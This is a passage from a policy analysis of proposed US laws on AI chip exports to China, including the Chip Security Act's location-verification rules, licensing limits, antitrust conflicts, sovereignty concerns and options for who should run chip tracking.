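This payment does little for security because it does not depend on how dangerous a sale is. It also gives the government a reason to approve more sales. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of H200s to China, the Treasury would receive $2.5 billion. The officials responsible for judging military risk would then work for an administration that makes money from each sale they approve.

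### The Chip Security Act

Congress has meanwhile put its own rules in the negotiated defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which the House Armed Services Committee's chairman released on 8 December 2026. The bill includes the Chip Security Act, which requires location checks; the AI OVERWATCH Act, which restricts sales to China; and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment.

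None of this was law on 9 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. The Senate and the president would still have to approve the bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so the bill's supporters had good reason to expect it to pass. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) described Congress as on track to pass the controls within days.

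The Chip Security Act has changed a great deal since it was introduced in May 2025. The original version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip that was exported, according to congress.wiki. A June 2026 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is slower and more flexible. The December bill keeps the central requirement that data-centre AI chips sold abroad have a security mechanism that can reveal diversion, according to the Korean newspaper 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026). The details below come from the June text, which the negotiators may have altered.

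Under the June text, the Commerce Department must first write rules for exported chips and decide whether the designer, the system maker or the exporter must carry out the checks. Commerce may also demand information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or shipping the chips, and may keep a record of each chip's location and current user. That power would cover the system makers and distributors whose customers Nvidia often cannot see. TSMC would not have to build in a mechanism, because the text exempts companies that only manufacture other companies' designs.

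Several kinds of mechanism would count:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements from a US company, its subsidiary or another body Commerce trusts that every chip is accounted for
- timing checks between the chip and a trusted landmark server
- any other method that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

A US company could use the statements only if it kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Microsoft could therefore vouch for its own data centre in Malaysia, but a Malaysian neocloud would probably need audits or timing checks. This saves effort where the risk is low, but two companies with identical racks in the same city could face different rules because they are headquartered in different countries.

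If the president signed these provisions in December 2026, the deadlines would fall as follows.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rules take effect on exported chips | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce reports on stronger mechanisms | 2 years, then yearly for three more | December 2028 for the first |
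| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | 2 years after each assessment | December 2030 after the first |

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects to this pace and to the word "periodic". An owner who knows the date of an audit can bring chips back for the day, so inspectors need to arrive unannounced. That argument is right, and Commerce could fix the problem in the rules, since nothing in the June text prevents random visits. As for the pace, the deadlines are only upper limits.

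One weakness in the text is that the rules need only go as far as Commerce's own recommendations, so an administration that disliked the law could recommend very little. It could also waive the requirements, but only if it found that they unduly burden American competitiveness, conflict with national security and leave a problem with foreign chips that its other powers cannot solve. It would also have to send Congress a detailed quantitative case 30 days beforehand.

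The clause on kill switches is narrower than supporters of the bill sometimes suggest. Nothing in the June text "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area. The same clause covers location checks that need physical changes to the hardware and mechanisms that would seriously weaken a chip's cybersecurity. But it does not forbid Commerce from requiring kill switches under its other powers, which the text expressly leaves alone.

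That difference matters because, in the later studies, Commerce would have to examine ways to prevent the unauthorised use of chips, which goes beyond locating them. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objected to an earlier version that had the government consider kill switches and mechanisms to check a chip's workload. The June text partly addresses this objection by telling Commerce to prioritise reducing confidentiality and security risks. Congress could settle the matter by changing "may be construed to direct" to a plain prohibition.

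### Congress's say over licences and rentals

The December text of the AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict lawful sales by requiring the Commerce Department to refuse every licence to sell chips above a set performance level to companies from China and other countries of concern. The ban would cover Nvidia's Blackwell generation. It would not expire automatically, but Commerce could change the performance level after 18 months, so an administration could allow Blackwell sales from mid-2028. By then, Blackwell would be at least one generation old.

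Less powerful controlled chips could still go to China, but shipments of each chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what US customers receive. BIS has already placed a similar condition on the H200, but it can drop its own rule at any time, whereas a president would need Congress to repeal a law.

Commerce would also have to send each application and draft licence to Congress at least 15 days before approving it. A committee could use that time to ask questions and embarrass the administration. Congress could hardly stop a sale that quickly, because it would normally have to pass a law, which the president could veto.

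The bill would direct Commerce to require licenses for large remote rentals of advanced chips to companies from countries of concern. BIS's November rule already does much of this, but its legal basis is less certain. The Export Control Reform Act covers the movement of goods, software and technology, but a company in Shanghai that rents a GPU in Malaysia receives only the results of a calculation. For years, BIS told cloud companies that providing computing power was not an export. Since 2024, US courts have become less willing to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a cloud company could plausibly challenge the rule. A clear instruction from Congress would remove most of that risk.

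### Buying power and lawsuits

A government can also influence vendors as a customer. From December 2027, an existing US law will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC or two Chinese memory makers. Agencies could likewise refuse to buy accelerators without component lists, audited firmware or signed location checks. Vendors rarely design a separate chip for one customer, so a feature the Pentagon required would usually reach all customers.

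But the government's orders are small compared with those of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. These companies could demand nearly any security feature that protects their own data centres. They have no similar reason to demand checks on smaller companies' chips, except perhaps to burden a competitor.

Outsiders would struggle to make vendors act through lawsuits. A victim of a cyberattack planned with smuggled GPUs would have to identify the chips and show that the vendor's conduct caused the harm. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack merely by failing to keep terrorists off services open to everyone. A chip vendor would make the same defense. Shareholders have an easier case, since they can point to a fall in the share price and to what executives told them. Their suits encourage executives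 to speak accurately about smuggling more than to prevent it.

A legislature could make vendors pay a fixed sum for every exported chip that nobody can account for. Vendors would then have a financial reason to track chips and could choose the cheapest way to do it. They would also have a reason to stop selling to small foreign buyers, who are the most expensive to check.

### When competition law gets in the way

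The market power that makes Nvidia useful to governments has also brought it under investigation. In 2024 the US Justice Department began examining complaints about Nvidia, including that it penalised customers who bought from rivals. French officials searched its offices in 2023, and France's competition authority warned the following year about the industry's dependence on Nvidia's CUDA software. The European Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a start-up whose software shares GPUs among users, and approved it without conditions in December 2024. Nvidia says it wins customers because its products are better.

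China's inquiry shows how one vendor can face conflicting legal requirements from two countries. When China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. US export controls later forbade many of those sales. In September 2025, during trade talks with the United States, the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law. The timing suggests that China was also using the case as leverage in the talks, as the theory of weaponized interdependence predicts.

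Security and competition can also conflict within one country. Suppose Nvidia refuses to sell to a neocloud that will not install Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia can defend this as a security measure if it makes the same demand of every similar customer. But if it exempts neoclouds in which it owns shares, such as CoreWeave, or is stricter with customers who also buy from AMD, the refusal looks more like punishment for disloyalty. Outsiders would need to see Nvidia's refusals and its reasons to tell which was happening.

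Joint action is riskier still. Nvidia and AMD might reasonably want to share a list of suspected smugglers, so that a buyer refused by one could not buy from the other. But an agreement between competitors not to supply someone may be an illegal boycott. A legal duty to refuse, or a government body that receives each vendor's suspicions and decides for all of them, would avoid this problem. This is one of the better arguments for a mandate, because even willing vendors could cooperate only with the government's help.

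### Who wants mandates

Mandates have bipartisan support in the United States. CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, backs the Chip Security Act mainly because of the dangers of advanced AI. Conservatives put more weight on rivalry with China. American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, the Heritage Foundation's lobbying arm, jointly urged House leaders to keep strong chip controls in the defence bill. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a hawkish think tank, cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three chip bills by July, with considerable support from both parties, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026).

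These groups would probably disagree about what comes next. The June text excludes all chips in the United States. A group worried about AI itself might want the same checks on American data centres, but a group worried about China has little reason to want them there.

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposes the tracking requirements as untested. Nvidia objects most strongly to kill switches and to losing the Chinese market. In 2025, with White House backing, it led a lobbying campaign that removed the GAIN AI Act from that year's defence bill. The act would have made vendors offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to China. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the new chip provisions. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Trump to confirm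 that Jensen Huang would not take part in negotiations with China.

Beijing rejects the controls entirely. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) reports that Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. Liu said that supply chains result from markets and the choices of businesses. China defends free choice selectively, since it has told companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 and opened a competition case against Nvidia.

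Buyers in other countries have more mixed interests. Many want American chips and do not want to help smugglers, but they also do not want a foreign government to decide how much computing power they may have. The diffusion rule left 17 of the European Union's 27 members outside the favoured group, and the European Commission protested. South Korean companies that buy Nvidia's chips would probably fall under the Chip Security Act, as the Busan Ilbo points out. The Dutch government has called the MATCH Act unacceptable because it extends American rules beyond American borders.

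### Private companies with public power

A vendor that decides who may have computing power makes decisions that people usually expect a government to make. It could cut off a customer because of a mistaken tip, or because the customer criticised it. The customer would have no right to see the evidence or to appeal. When one vendor sells nearly all GPUs, its refusal to supply a customer comes close to banning that customer from buying them.

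Supporters of mandates can answer that vendors already have the power to refuse customers. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed without a legal order, and during a shortage it chooses which customers to supply. A precise law can reduce that discretion by stating what counts as a good reason to refuse. But a vague duty to avoid "risky" customers would increase a vendor's power, because it could refuse almost anyone and blame the law. It would also refuse too many customers, since it could be punished for a bad sale but not for an unfair refusal.

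Under laws against money laundering, many banks closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer companies in poor countries because checking each customer cost more than the account earned. Vendors could refuse to serve small neoclouds in Malaysia or Brazil for the same reason. A government can limit the damage by requiring vendors to explain their refusals, reviewing contested refusals quickly, and protecting vendors that made a careful decision in good faith.

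### Whether mandates cost sales

Opponents of strict controls argue that such controls alienate partners and push them towards rivals, according to Mondaq's summary of the debate over the GAIN AI Act. They would rather the United States export its full range of AI technology widely, so that foreign buyers do not come to depend on Chinese products.

The companies themselves are divided. In June 2026, a group of them publicly supported the Chip Security Act and denied that it would hurt sales abroad, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Supporters argue that checks could even increase exports, because Washington could allow more chips to Malaysia or Indonesia if it could see that they stayed there. The bill's June text asks Commerce to recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, but it does not promise buyers anything,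 and a firm promise would be a much better selling point.

The direct cost of timing checks is unlikely to drive buyers away. Even at the higher estimate, running the landmark servers for a year would cost about $2 for each chip Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. Investigations would add to this, but the total would still be tiny compared with the price of a GPU. Distrust is the larger commercial risk, though distrustful buyers have few alternatives for now because Huawei cannot meet demand in China. If a mandate covered every American vendor, buyers also couldn't avoid the checks by switching from Nvidia to AMD or Google.

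The objection is stronger for the ban on Blackwell sales, which would cost Nvidia money in China and give Huawei a protected market. Supporters accept that loss because they think China's shortage of computing power matters more to the United States than Nvidia's sales. Someone could reasonably support location checks in Malaysia and oppose the ban on sales to China, or the reverse, although the defence bill combines the two in a single vote.

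### One state's rules in other states' data centres

A country that uses AI to run its hospitals, banks and public services will depend on chips that are subject to American law. Even if the checks reveal only locations, the US government would hold a list of where the country's AI computers are and who uses them. It could use the list to choose targets for sanctions, and a foreign spy who stole the list could choose targets for hacking.

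The usual reply is that buyers accept conditions on other sensitive goods, such as fighter aircraft and nuclear fuel, and can refuse to buy. That is fair for a buyer with alternatives, but less convincing when one country's companies supply most of the world's accelerators and the product is as widely useful as electricity. Buyers of nuclear fuel also have an international agency and a treaty that set out what inspectors may do. By contrast, the US government has changed its rules for chip buyers repeatedly in two years, which may be less time than it takes to plan and build a data centre.

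Recent American policy gives both sides some support. The December bill exempts existing factories in China owned by companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix from its new equipment controls, so Congress adjusts its rules for partners. But it would also extend US controls to the equipment of allies that do not adopt matching restrictions by a deadline. A buyer could reasonably expect Washington to treat chips the same way the next time it wants a concession.

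The sovereignty problem would shrink if host countries did more of the enforcement. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or tranship American AI chips. If Malaysia also ran the landmark servers and inspections on its territory, it could tell BIS that a shipment was still in place without handing over a list of every user. The United States would have to trust Malaysian officials, some of whom might face pressure from local companies or from China. It could check their reports through occasional joint inspections, which would be less intrusive than monitoring every chip from Washington.

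### Who should run the controls

Vendors, governments and independent bodies each have something the others lack.

| Operator | What it brings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Its chips' keys and firmware, and records of direct sales | Its reports can cost it customers |
| Government | Intelligence, investigators and power to punish | Can use the controls in unrelated disputes |
| Independent body | No sales to protect, and can serve several vendors | Needs funding, access and somebody to enforce its findings |

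Vendors are the natural choice for the technical work. Only Nvidia can fix its firmware or issue certificates for its chips, and a government that took over these tasks would gain the access that foreign buyers fear. But Nvidia should not be the only one to see the results of location checks, because of the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid.

An independent body could collect the results from Nvidia, AMD and Google in one format and notice when the same buyer appears in several of their records. It would need income that did not depend on pleasing those companies. If each vendor hired its own auditor, auditors would have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. A fixed fee on each exported chip, paid into a common fund, would be safer.

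A government should decide whether to refuse or punish a customer, because it can hear evidence in secret, give the customer a right of appeal and answer to voters for mistakes. The US Commerce Department would need more staff to do this. A court or an independent reviewer should also be able to overrule its decisions, especially when the customer is a foreign company caught up in a trade dispute.

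Independence would not fully protect a chip-tracking body from political use, since the United States and its allies have used even SWIFT against other countries' banks. Washington could use an American body this way even more easily. To reassure foreign buyers, the vendors and governments involved could keep the body's records in several countries, let it store only each chip's location and not its workload, and require more than one government to agree before it released a customer's name.
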